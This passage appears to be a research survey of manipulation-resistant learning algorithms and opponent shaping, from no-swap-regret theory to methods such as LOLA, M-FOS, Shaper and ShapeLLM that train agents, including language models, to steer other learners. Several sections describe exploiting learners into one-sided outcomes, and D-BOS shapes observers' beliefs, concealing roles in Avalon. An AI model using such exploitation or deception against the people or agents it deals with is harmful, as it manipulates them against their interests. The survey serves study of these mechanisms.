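Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every no-swap-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal. Multiplicative weights and its relatives are not, in a sizeable class of games. In their example, which comes from research on contracts, the teacher chooses between N and Y, and the learner has three actions with these payoffs:

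| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 0 | −1/6 | −1/2 |
| **Y** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose the teacher plays Y twice as often as N for the first 600 rounds of a 1,200-round game, and only N after that. B and C have equal running totals throughout the first half. If the learner chooses C, it has earned 100 by halfway. Once the teacher switches to N, C's total falls faster than B's, so a mean-based learner plays B for the last 600 rounds and loses the 100. It would have kept the 100 by playing A in those rounds.

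The learner gets 0, its security level, which it could have guaranteed by always playing A. No outcome on any no-regret algorithm's menu is worse for the learner. If the learner removed this outcome from its menu, a teacher that would have chosen it would have to choose another, and the learner would do at least as well. The learner can remove it and still have a valid menu because the no-swap-regret menu doesn't contain it.

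Arunachaleswaran and colleagues generalize this into a test, which they prove for menus with finitely many corners. A no-regret algorithm is Pareto-optimal exactly when every outcome on its menu that leaves the learner at its security level is also on the no-swap-regret menu. Multiplicative weights fails the test in this game, and still fails if the payoffs change slightly. However, the algorithm that dominates it often isn't a no-swap-regret algorithm, so switching to one isn't always an improvement against every teacher.

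Pareto-optimality is a weak standard that infinitely many algorithms meet. One is to always play Right in the game of Up and Down. This earns the learner nothing against the teacher we have been considering, but any rule that does better against that teacher does worse against some other. The rule that plays Right until the first Down is also Pareto-optimal, and it earns the learner 2. But a teacher that wanted to hurt this learner could play Down once and Up from then on. The learner would then earn nothing, even though its security level is 0.67.

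### Auctions, poker and other richer games

In an auction, a bidder often knows what the item is worth to it before it bids, so its strategy is a plan with a bid for every possible value. In poker, a plan covers every hand and every stage of the betting. Swap regret is hard to define for plans, because different mixtures of plans can produce the same behaviour. Take a bidder that bids high half the time, whatever the item is worth. It could be randomising between "always bid high" and "always bid low", or between "bid high only if the value is high" and "bid high only if the value is low". Replacing "always bid high" with another plan would affect the bidder only in the first case.

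Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid this problem with *profile swap regret*, which depends only on the average outcome of the whole game. This outcome can be split in many ways into parts that each pair one fixed strategy for the learner with one for the teacher. The gain for a part is how much more the learner would get by best-responding to the teacher's strategy, and the gain for a split is the average over its parts, weighted by their size. Profile swap regret is the lowest gain among all possible splits, multiplied by the number of rounds.

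Their main theorem is that a learner in these games resists manipulation by every possible teacher if and only if its profile swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. As in simpler games, algorithms with this property all share the same smallest menu and are Pareto-optimal.

An efficient algorithm can keep profile swap regret growing only in proportion to √*T* over *T* rounds, even though calculating this regret for a given record of play is NP-hard. An older definition of swap regret treats each complete plan as a separate action. Minimizing that regret also protects the learner, but in sequential games the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially as the learner aims for lower regret per round.

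The theorem assumes that the learner sees the teacher's strategy after each round. A learner that sees only what its own strategies would have earned must meet a stricter condition, called polytope swap regret.

### Several learners and one teacher

Sellers in an online marketplace may each use a learning algorithm to set prices while the owner sets the rules. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers even if none of them has any swap regret.

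In their example, the teacher and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the teacher, and the teacher earns 1 if the learners disagree. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method, so they always share the same action probabilities, but they draw their actions independently. If the teacher alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to fifty-fifty and disagree about half the time, which is the highest rate the teacher can achieve.

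A fixed mixture earns less than alternating. Even if the teacher flips a fair coin every round, one number comes up more often by chance, both learners lean towards it, and they disagree less often. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage for alternating of only about 0.00001 per round, but it doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

They call a group of learners *jointly non-manipulable* if, whatever the teacher's payoffs are, no plan that changes over time earns the teacher more in the long run than its best fixed mixture of actions. Their main theorem is that several learners can achieve this without sharing any private source of randomness, while each also has no swap regret.

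The learners' target is the set of outcomes in which they play a Nash equilibrium among themselves in reply to a fixed mixed strategy by the teacher. In every round, they compute an equilibrium of an auxiliary game with an imaginary teacher, whose payoff is higher the further it pushes the record of play in the direction that record has already strayed from the target. The learners then play their part of that equilibrium. Whatever the real teacher does, the average outcome after *T* rounds is within √(2/*T*) of the target set.

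Computing equilibria is slow in large games, and Collina and colleagues prove that there is no general way to avoid it. They construct a teacher whose best available payoff in any round equals the most that either learner could gain by changing its action. This teacher earns nothing only when the learners are at a Nash equilibrium, so learners that keep its payoff close to zero must find approximate equilibria. An efficient method of joint protection with low ordinary regret would therefore also provide an efficient randomised way to compute Nash equilibria.

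Joint protection also depends on every learner following the agreed algorithm. Each learner can check this by comparing its own payoffs with what it would expect if the others complied. If the difference becomes too large, it switches permanently to Blum and Mansour's method, which protects it from swap regret but doesn't restore joint protection.

### Learners on a budget

Programs that bid for advertising usually have to make a budget last. Fikioris and colleagues study games in which every action has a cost as well as a payoff, and each player can always choose to do nothing for free. No learner with a budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves, because it may run out of budget before better opportunities arrive or save for opportunities that never come.

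Fikioris and colleagues therefore require low regret, relative to the learner's best response within its budget, only over stretches in which the teacher keeps to one mixture. They also change the benchmark for manipulation to a *budgeted Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the teacher commits to at most two phases with a fixed mixture in each, and the learner plays its best response within its budget. A teacher with a budget may do better by spending heavily in one phase and lightly in the other, for instance if only heavy spending changes the learner's response. One phase is enough if the teacher has no budget limit.

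They prove that one efficient algorithm achieves both goals in every such game without ever exceeding the learner's budget. The teacher's total payoff exceeds the benchmark by at most an amount proportional to √*T*. The learner's regret over each steady stretch has a similar limit, provided there are only a few such stretches. The learner must see what each of its actions would have earned and cost, but it doesn't need to see the teacher's moves or know the teacher's payoffs.

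The algorithm forecasts the payoffs and costs of the next round and best-responds to the forecast. Without budgets, the learner has no swap regret if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that for each choice, they match the average outcome over the rounds in which the learner makes it. Each choice is then a best response to what the teacher did in those rounds, as the proof of the cap requires.

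With a budget, the best response is often a mixture of two actions, such as buying 37 per cent of the time, and the forecasts have to be right on average for every percentage. Even that doesn't ensure low regret. Two wrong forecasts can lead to the same cautious action and cancel each other out, so the learner never discovers a better action within its budget. The algorithm therefore also tracks errors in forecast costs, and gives them more weight when the budget is tight.

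### The price of being a follower

A learner that can't be manipulated still adapts to the teacher's strategy, so the teacher keeps the advantage of committing first. This works well for the learner in the stag hunt, but not in chicken.

The learner does even worse in the game of Up and Down. It earns 0.67, which is less than the 1 it would earn in the Nash equilibrium and no more than its security level. It would earn 2 if the teacher could commit only to a single action.

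A learner can sometimes do better by allowing some manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite research on contracts in which both sides earn more when the learner uses a manipulable no-regret algorithm. To design such a learner, they start with the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that leave the learner with no ordinary regret and give it more utility than its security level. Adding any finite number of these outcomes produces another Pareto-optimal algorithm.

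The game with Top and Bottom shows how this can work. A no-swap-regret learner holds the teacher to 0 a round there, and earns at most 0.05 itself. Now suppose that the learner offers to repeat the following ten rounds:

| Rounds | Teacher plays | Learner plays | Teacher's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Bottom | Right | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Bottom | Mid | −4 | 2 |
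| **All 10** | | | **2** | **2.25** |

The teacher now averages 0.2 and the learner 0.225, so both do better than before. The learner has no ordinary regret, since no fixed action would have earned it more than 0 over the ten rounds. But it has swap regret, because it would gain 3 by replacing Right with Mid, though the teacher would then have no reason to accept the offer.

If the teacher departs from the schedule, the learner falls back on a no-swap-regret algorithm instead of punishing the teacher as Godfather does. If the learner has misjudged what the teacher wants, it still has its no-regret guarantee. The addition can still hurt the learner, because a teacher with different payoffs might choose the new outcome over one the learner would have preferred.

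Which algorithm a learner should use depends on what it knows about the teacher. In *Menus*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues describe using a learning algorithm as a commitment to which the other player responds. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) consider a learner that knows only how likely the teacher is to have various payoffs. They show how to construct an algorithm that brings this learner's average payoff within any chosen margin of the best possible.

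## Shaping agents that learn by gradient updates

The teachers described so far follow plans that a person wrote or an algorithm calculated, but an agent can also learn to teach during its own training. In *opponent shaping*, a developer trains an agent to account for and influence the learning of the agents it plays with. The usual target is a *naive learner*, which updates its policy as if the other agents were a fixed part of its environment.

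### Looking one update ahead

Much of this research builds on LOLA, a method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). LOLA adds one term to the ordinary policy gradient. The game of Up, Down, Left and Right is simple enough that we can derive that term by hand.

Let the teacher play Up with probability *p* and the learner play Right with probability *y*, and call their expected payoffs *U* and *V*. A naive learner with step size η changes its policy to

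next *y* = *y* + η × ∂*V*/∂*y*

A LOLA teacher assumes that this update is coming and tries to raise the payoff it will get afterwards. For a small update, that payoff is approximately

*U*(*p*, next *y*) ≈ *U*(*p*, *y*) + η × ∂*V*/∂*y* × ∂*U*/∂*y*

The teacher then adjusts *p* in the direction that increases this expression, which is given by

∂*U*/∂*p* + η × ∂*U*/∂*y* × ∂²*V*/∂*p*∂*y*

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second, the shaping term, is the product of the learner's step size, how much the teacher gains when the learner plays Right more often, and how strongly playing Up pushes the learner towards Right. (LOLA ignores any effect of *p* on ∂*U*/∂*y*, but there is none in this game.) For neural networks, *p* and *y* become long lists of parameters and the second derivative becomes a large matrix.

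In this game, *U* is 2 − *p* + 2*y* and ∂*V*/∂*y* is 3*p* − 1, so the expression equals −1 + 6η. Playing Up lowers the teacher's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 6η through the learner's next update. If η is 0.01, the total is −0.94 and the teacher still moves towards Down. It would have to look 17 updates ahead before the gain exceeded the loss.

### What LOLA achieved and where it fails

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two naive learners ended up defecting and averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06.

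In matching pennies, the LOLA agents settled on choosing heads half the time, which is the only equilibrium, while naive learners kept swinging between predictable strategies. Foerster and colleagues suggest that LOLA agents anticipate that exploiting a bias in the other's play will make them easier to exploit after the other's next update.

LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid and pick up coins of both colours. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

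To calculate the shaping term, however, a LOLA teacher must know the learner's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. When LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters from observed moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60 per cent. The second derivatives are also hard to estimate from samples of play, and noisy estimates make training unstable.

LOLA's assumption is also wrong when both agents use LOLA, since each treats the other as a naive learner. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) shows how much harm this can do in a version of chicken where each player loses 100 in a crash and gains only 1 by driving straight at an opponent who swerves. After a single update, LOLA usually drives straight to make the other swerve. This earns it 0.94 per round against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents average −85.96. Each could assume that the other uses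 LOLA, but then that assumption would be wrong too, and the calculation would require third derivatives.

### Treating a learner's training as one long game

Lu and colleagues avoid these problems with M-FOS, which treats a whole run of the learner's training as a single game, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is one episode of the ordinary game. The state is the pair of policies the two players used in the last episode. The teacher's action is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is its total payoff in that episode. The learner then updates its policy, which produces the next state. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that a record of play can replace the policies in the state if it represents them well enough.

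The teacher maximises its total reward over the whole run. It can do this with standard reinforcement learning or by trial and error with many variants of itself, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the learner's update or know the learning rule.

The longer horizon matters even in the game of Up and Down. Suppose the learner starts at Left, has a step size of 0.01 and updates after every round for 100 rounds. A teacher that always plays Down earns 200. One that always plays Up brings the learner fully to Right after 50 rounds and earns 249. A teacher that plays Up for 50 rounds and then Down for 50 earns 274.5, because the learner moves back towards Left only slowly.

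M-FOS learned a similar strategy in the prisoner's dilemma. It first played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and outright defection. It averaged −0.51 per round, and the learner averaged −2.14. The learner would have got at least −2 by always defecting, so its score was lower than any that Press and Dyson's extortion can impose. This worked because a naive learner takes many updates to reach its best response. Against a learner that found its best response to each new policy before playing, M-FOS settled on something close to ordinary extortion and averaged −0.71.

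LOLA can be exploited too. Foerster and colleagues had found that a second-order version of LOLA, which anticipates LOLA's own update, gained nothing against LOLA, but they warned that a broader search might find a weakness. M-FOS then exploited LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09.

Chicken was harder for M-FOS because it normally starts from a random policy, and LOLA drives straight before M-FOS can influence it. M-FOS averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87. When M-FOS could also choose its starting policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

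Two M-FOS agents learned to reciprocate rather than exploit each other after a training schedule that began with naive learners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

### One agent with a long memory

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to choose how the first should play. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) replace both with Shaper, a single network whose memory lasts through the learner's whole training run. Shaper can remember what the learner just did, which it needs in order to reward or punish the learner, and how the learner's behaviour has changed over many episodes.

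The table compares Shaper with M-FOS and with Good Shepherd, an earlier method that trains a fixed policy with no memory of previous episodes. It lists what each teacher and its naive learner earned in the prisoner's dilemma and in a larger version played on a grid.

| Teacher | Prisoner's dilemma, per round (teacher, learner) | Grid version, per episode (teacher, learner) |
|---|---|---|
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 5.56, 5.56 |
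| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 22.44, 21.49 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, Shaper comes close to the most one-sided outcome possible, in which the learner always cooperates and the teacher always defects. In the grid version, both players gain from the teaching. Agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when they interact, the mix each agent has collected determines how likely it is to cooperate. Early on, Shaper picks up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins. The learner is left with mostly cooperate coins, gets some reward from using them, and learns to collect more.

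Khan and colleagues also tested whether Shaper adapts when teaching stops working. They froze the learner's policy after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the frozen policy and averaged −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory of earlier episodes.

### When the learner updates on a batch

A reinforcement learner usually plays a batch of games in parallel and makes one update based on all of them. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* shows that this batching changes how a teacher should assign credit for its actions, and presents a corrected method called COALA-PG.

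Suppose a teacher plays 16 parallel games against the same learner, and cooperating at some point in one game lowers the teacher's payoff by 1. If the teacher cooperated at that point in all 16 games, the learner's next update would raise the teacher's later payoff by 3 per game. Cooperating in only one game has a sixteenth of that effect on the update, but the updated learner plays in all 16 games. The teacher therefore loses 1 and later gains 3/16 in each game, or 3 in total.

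A method that follows each game separately counts the whole loss but only one game's share of the benefit. It scores the action as −1 + 3/16, or about −0.81, so the teacher learns not to cooperate. M-FOS has the same problem when trained by policy gradients, because it averages later payoffs across the batch but counts the current game's payoff in full.

COALA-PG instead gives each action the weight

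(rest of this episode's payoff in this game + later episodes' payoffs in all games) / *B*

where *B* is the number of games in the batch. In the example, this is (−1 + 3)/16, which is positive. The method then adds up the contributions from all the games instead of averaging them, because otherwise the signal would vanish in large batches. The resulting gradient is correct on average and doesn't require second derivatives or access to the learner's parameters.

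In the prisoner's dilemma, the teacher faced naive learners for 20 episodes of ten rounds, with 16 games in each batch. COALA-PG agents first got the learners to defect less, then exploited them near the end. M-FOS, using the same network, defected from the start and earned less. When the training partners included both naive learners and other learning-aware agents, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other, while agents trained with M-FOS or the game-by-game method ended up defecting.

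The paper also uses a small grid game about a shared resource. Apples grow faster when a nearby river is clean, but agents can't pick apples while they are cleaning. Agents can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to zap less and clean more. The learners did more than their share of the cleaning but still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

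### A simpler route through advantages

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, shape the other agent without differentiating through its learning or simulating a whole training run. They assume only that it tries to maximise its own payoff and chooses actions more often the more valuable they are to it. Their method uses *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is for an agent than its average prospects in that situation. It replaces the agent's own advantage in the usual policy gradient with

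own advantage now + βγ × (sum of own past advantages, discounted) × other's advantage now

where β sets the strength of shaping and γ is the discount factor. If the agent has been doing well, the extra term makes it more likely to choose actions that benefit the other. If it has been doing badly, the term favours actions that hurt the other. This works as teaching because the other's earlier moves helped produce the present situation. A benefit now makes those moves more valuable to it, so it has more reason to repeat them.

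In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, the agents cooperate with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and constant defectors can't exploit them. Duque and colleagues also prove that LOLA's shaping term can take a similar form under certain conditions. Another of their theorems implies that the extra term can't move two agents that are already at mutual defection, because the term is zero at any Nash equilibrium.

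The method still needs an estimate of the other agent's payoffs. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends it to more than two players by adding one such term for each other player. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

### Shaping what others believe

In some games, influencing other agents' beliefs matters more than influencing their parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) studies games with hidden roles. In Avalon, for example, two of the five players are spies, and the others try to identify them.

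D-BOS keeps an estimate of what each observer believes about the agent's role and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the agent is a spy. The agent then does something that a spy would do with probability 0.2 and a loyal player would do with probability 0.6. The observer's belief that the agent is a spy falls to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36), or about 18 per cent.

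D-BOS calculates how a change in the agent's policy would alter the observer's beliefs over the next few moves, and a separate network estimates how valuable those beliefs would be to the agent. The mathematics has the same structure as LOLA's, with the observer's belief in place of the learner's parameters. A belief about a few possible roles can be represented by a few numbers, and Bayes' rule is a known formula, so the calculation needs only first derivatives.

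In Avalon, D-BOS won 42 per cent of games when it looked three moves ahead, compared with 34 per cent for an agent trained without shaping. Its win rate rose to 56 per cent when it modelled each observer's view separately, even though it looked only one move ahead. An agent rewarded directly for deception won 24 per cent. D-BOS has no built-in preference for deception and can reveal or conceal its role, whichever helps it win.

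The evidence from other games is weaker. In a visually complex rescue game, D-BOS won about 21 per cent of games when it looked three moves ahead and 7 per cent at five moves, compared with 10 per cent without shaping. Errors in the estimated beliefs add up over time, so a longer horizon can make the training signal worse. The margins of error are wide. D-BOS also gained little in a version of the Coin Game where roles kept changing. Sane and colleagues tested D-BOS only against opponents that had trained alongside it. They left out LOLA, M-FOS and Advantage Alignment because running them on these games would have taken too much computation.

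Because a player's role is fixed within each game, D-BOS is also closer to signalling than to teaching.

### Discovering the update rule

The methods above either use a learning rule designed by researchers or leave the rule implicit in the network that plays the game. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a separate network, DUOS, to serve as the rule. After each match, DUOS takes in how often each situation arose, what the opponent did in it and how much its agent earned. It then outputs how much to change the agent's probability of each action in each situation. The agent starts every run with a random policy, so all its skill comes from the rule.

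Lee and colleagues trained DUOS to maximise its agent's payoff over runs of 100 matches. At first, 40 per cent of the opponents were copies of itself, 40 per cent were naive learners, and the rest nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. Later they added opponents trained to exploit it, which cut its measured exploitability in matching pennies from 0.376 to 0.144.

When DUOS played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with DUOS using its final policy from the start, to test whether that policy alone could explain the result. The learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds, which is good evidence that the earlier matches had taught it to cooperate.

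When two copies of DUOS played each other, they were cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds by the end. Training rewarded each copy for the two copies' average payoff, so this is less surprising than it looks. The result would be more informative if each copy had tried to maximise only its own payoff.

In tournaments covering five games, DUOS had the best average score of the four methods that played them all, ahead of Shaper, M-FOS and naive learning. It came first only in the prisoner's dilemma, where it lost six of its eight individual contests but earned the most overall. In chicken, it used the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma and often crashed into Shaper and M-FOS because neither side would give way. Lee and colleagues left out Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce its published results with their own implementation.

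### What limits scale

The results are strongest in very small games. The Coin Game has too many situations to adjust separately, so Lee and colleagues had to simplify DUOS. The simplified version discovered a rule almost identical to ordinary policy gradient learning. This rule came third out of five and did not shape its opponents.

The Coin Game is a poor test of teaching. Khan and colleagues found that Good Shepherd, which couldn't remember what the other agent had done, did about as well as Shaper. The positions of the agents and coins often show who has just defected, so an agent can retaliate without remembering anything. A skilled teacher can also grab every coin before a beginner reaches one, which stops the beginner from learning. To rule this out, Khan and colleagues recommend checking that a new learner can still improve against a fully trained agent.

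Training in larger games also takes far more computation, since a teacher has to observe a learner changing over many episodes to see the effects of its own actions. In the apple game, each training iteration for a COALA-PG teacher used 512 learners, each playing 32 parallel games for 100 episodes of 64 steps, or about 105 million steps in total. Training took 3,000 iterations. In a related experiment, the naive learners started as copies of the teachers, because learning from scratch could have taken too many episodes.

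Long horizons are also difficult for the training methods. When Khan and colleagues trained M-FOS with policy gradients in the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, it earned only 7.42 per episode, less than half of what it earned with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies randomly change the teacher's parameters, test the altered versions over whole training runs, and move towards the changes that earned more. They can handle long delays between an action and its effect, but they learn only from the total score of each run.

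Most of these experiments also have just two players, with the teacher taking part in every game the learner trains on. A system that learns from many users would be much harder to influence profitably. In the example with 16 games, if the teacher plays only one and strangers play the other 15, the teacher still gives up 1 by cooperating but gets back only 3/16. The strangers share the rest of the benefit.

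## Steering language-model agents through what they experience

A teacher's moves can change a language-model agent through its weights or its context. If a developer keeps training the model on its own interactions, the moves influence its weights, and the lesson carries over into later games. If the weights are frozen, the model can adapt only to what is in its context, which may be the record of the current game or notes stored from earlier ones.

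### Teaching through further training

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) introduces ShapeLLM, which adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Shaper keeps its memory in the hidden state of a recurrent network. The transformers behind language models lack such a state, so ShapeLLM puts a summary of earlier play into the prompt.

The teacher and the learner both started as gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters. Each chose its move by producing a single token, such as C or D, without reasoning first, and received a penalty for any token that didn't represent a move. The learner's prompt contained the payoffs and both players' last moves. The teacher's prompt also contained a running count of past outcomes, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3".

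Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. After every episode, the learner updated its weights by a standard policy-gradient method to increase its payoff per episode. The teacher updated only at the end of a trial, to increase its total payoff over the five episodes. The teacher's counts carried over between episodes, so they reflected how the learner's behaviour was changing.

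The table lists average payoffs per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

| Game | Two naive learners | Teacher | Its learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
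| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the teacher | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the learner ended up cooperating in nearly every round while the teacher defected. Like the learner that M-FOS taught, this learner earned less than it would have by always defecting. The teacher's cooperation fell sharply early in training, levelled off while the learner kept cooperating, and then slowly declined to almost nothing.

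Poor exploration may explain part of this result. A learner that almost never defects gets little evidence of what defection would earn. When Garcia Segura and colleagues listed the actions in reverse order, both models initially cooperated in about 99 per cent of rounds, and some runs stayed at that rate until the researchers added a reward for varying the moves.

In matching pennies, the learner could have averaged zero by choosing at random. The teacher could win almost every round only because the learner's moves had become predictable. The researchers had cut the learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value in this game, because naive learners otherwise settled on fixed choices. The lower rate may also have made the learner slower to change a predictable pattern of play.

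When two naive learners played chicken, they settled on one of the two equilibria, and the player who benefited varied from run to run. The teacher always got the equilibrium it preferred by driving straight more often early in training.

Teaching helped both players in the stag hunt, where nine out of ten pairs of naive learners had settled on the worse equilibrium. It also helped the learner in the last game in the table, where the researchers raised the teacher's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 without changing the learner's payoffs. They had considered giving the teacher the sum of both players' payoffs instead, but cooperation would then be the teacher's best move whatever the learner did, so the learner could safely defect.

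The results didn't depend on how cooperative the learner was at the start. The researchers varied this by changing the letters that stood for the two actions, and the teacher still earned at least 3.95 in the prisoner's dilemma. It earned less, 3.50, when the prompt presented the payoffs as a table. Giving a naive learner counts from the current episode, without the teacher's longer horizon, made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. The counts seemed to help in chicken, but after the researchers changed the opponent's action letters, the player with the counts ended up in its worse equilibrium every time.

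However, the researchers trained a new teacher for each learner and tested the two together, so it is unclear whether a teacher could steer a model it hadn't trained with.

### Inferring the partner's strategy

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) examines how a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model learns about its opponent from the record of play. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each against five types of scripted opponent, with the last ten rounds in its prompt. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Das and Dube measured the probability it gave to each opponent type and how likely it was to defect.

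The model's estimate of its opponent usually settled before its choice of action did. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, it cooperated for seven rounds before switching to defection, the most profitable response, for the remaining 23. It did worse against tit-for-tat. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, and kept defecting. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where its reasoning ended with the wrong opponent type, it had identified the right one earlier.

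Part of the problem is that after ten rounds of mutual defection, the record looks the same whether the teacher is playing tit-for-tat or always defecting. To reward cooperation, a teacher must therefore sometimes cooperate first, or the learner may never find out that a reward is available.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fits computer programs to the moves that people and language models make against scripted opponents. The best-fitting programs forecast the opponent's next move from patterns in its past moves, but do not account for how the opponent may be responding to the player. By this measure, both people and language models are learners rather than teachers, which helps explain why they have trouble exploiting opponents that adapt to them.

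Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that reasoning models can learn to respond well to a partner's whole strategy. In Kang's model, the agent starts with a list of strategies its partner might be using and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then draws one strategy at random according to those probabilities and plans a best response to it.

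Acting on one guess instead of the whole distribution can lower the agent's payoff. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws from the distribution would give different strategies. With two strategies at 90 and 10 per cent, this limit is 0.18, and at 99 and 1 per cent, it is about 0.02. The agent therefore gets closer to a best response as evidence builds up, and if every player behaves this way, play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

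The proof assumes that the partner's true strategy is on the list and that the record eventually rules out any alternative that would require a different response. It also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors.

Godfather and extortion strategies should work on a learner like this because it plans around its partner's reactions. It would be harder to trick with a strategy that changes halfway through, if that strategy were on its list. The proof would not protect the learner against a strategy that wasn't on the list.

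Kang tested three ways of choosing moves with Qwen 3.5-27B, which played copies of itself for at least 200 rounds in each of five games. In the prompt, Kang described a cooperative strategy and told the model to expect its partner to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200, the model never followed the cooperative path when it chose its move directly or when it predicted its partner's next move and responded to it. With the third method, Kang's full procedure, it followed the path at least 99.5 per cent of the time. This fell to between 73 and 79 per cent when the model also had to learn its own payoffs from noisy observations.

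These results provide little evidence of what the model would learn by itself. The prompt gave it a correct belief about the partner, and the procedure simulated the candidate strategies and picked the best one for the model. None of the partners was trying to mislead it.

### Following trends and defaults

A model can also use the record without reasoning about the other players. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* with groups of 50 agents. In each of six rounds, the agents see a price and decide whether to join a project that is worth more to each participant as more agents join. In equilibrium, participation depends only on the current price, so the order of earlier prices should not matter.

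The main results are for GPT-5. When prices rose steadily and the agents' payoffs depended only weakly on each other, three rounds of history cut the typical gap between actual and equilibrium participation from 6.2 agents to 0.8. When the same prices jumped between high and low, the gap was still 6.5 with all the history available, about the same as when agents faced each price in isolation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents behave more as if they were extrapolating trends than reasoning about each other.

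But history did help in another of their jumping sequences, where three rounds of it cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3. The gaps also varied widely between price orders when the agents saw no history, although the order shouldn't matter then. Equilibrium is also an imperfect benchmark, because if the other 49 agents join too often, an agent that correctly learns this may do better by departing from equilibrium.

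If language models do extrapolate trends, a teacher could exploit a model by cooperating a little more often in each round and then defecting once the model predicted that cooperation would continue. Rewards and punishments might work less well because they make the record of play more irregular.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), suggests that some models mostly follow a default. In its game, six players have 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120, everyone loses their savings with a known probability. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, even though this could only cost them money.

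The researchers then put each model in a group with five scripted partners. The models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute an equal share. In other games, the best response was different. When the partners always contributed 4 units, for example, the model should have contributed nothing, because the partners would reach the target in six rounds without help. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed an average of 4.5 units in these games, and Grok 4.20 contributed an average of 32.9.

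The title overstates the finding, though. For four of the models, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions when partners gave a fixed amount. Most models also contributed less when more of their partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which tended to overpay. The models responded to their partners, but not in the way that would have earned them the most. Several could correctly say which of two strategies had the higher expected payoff, but this made little difference to how they played.

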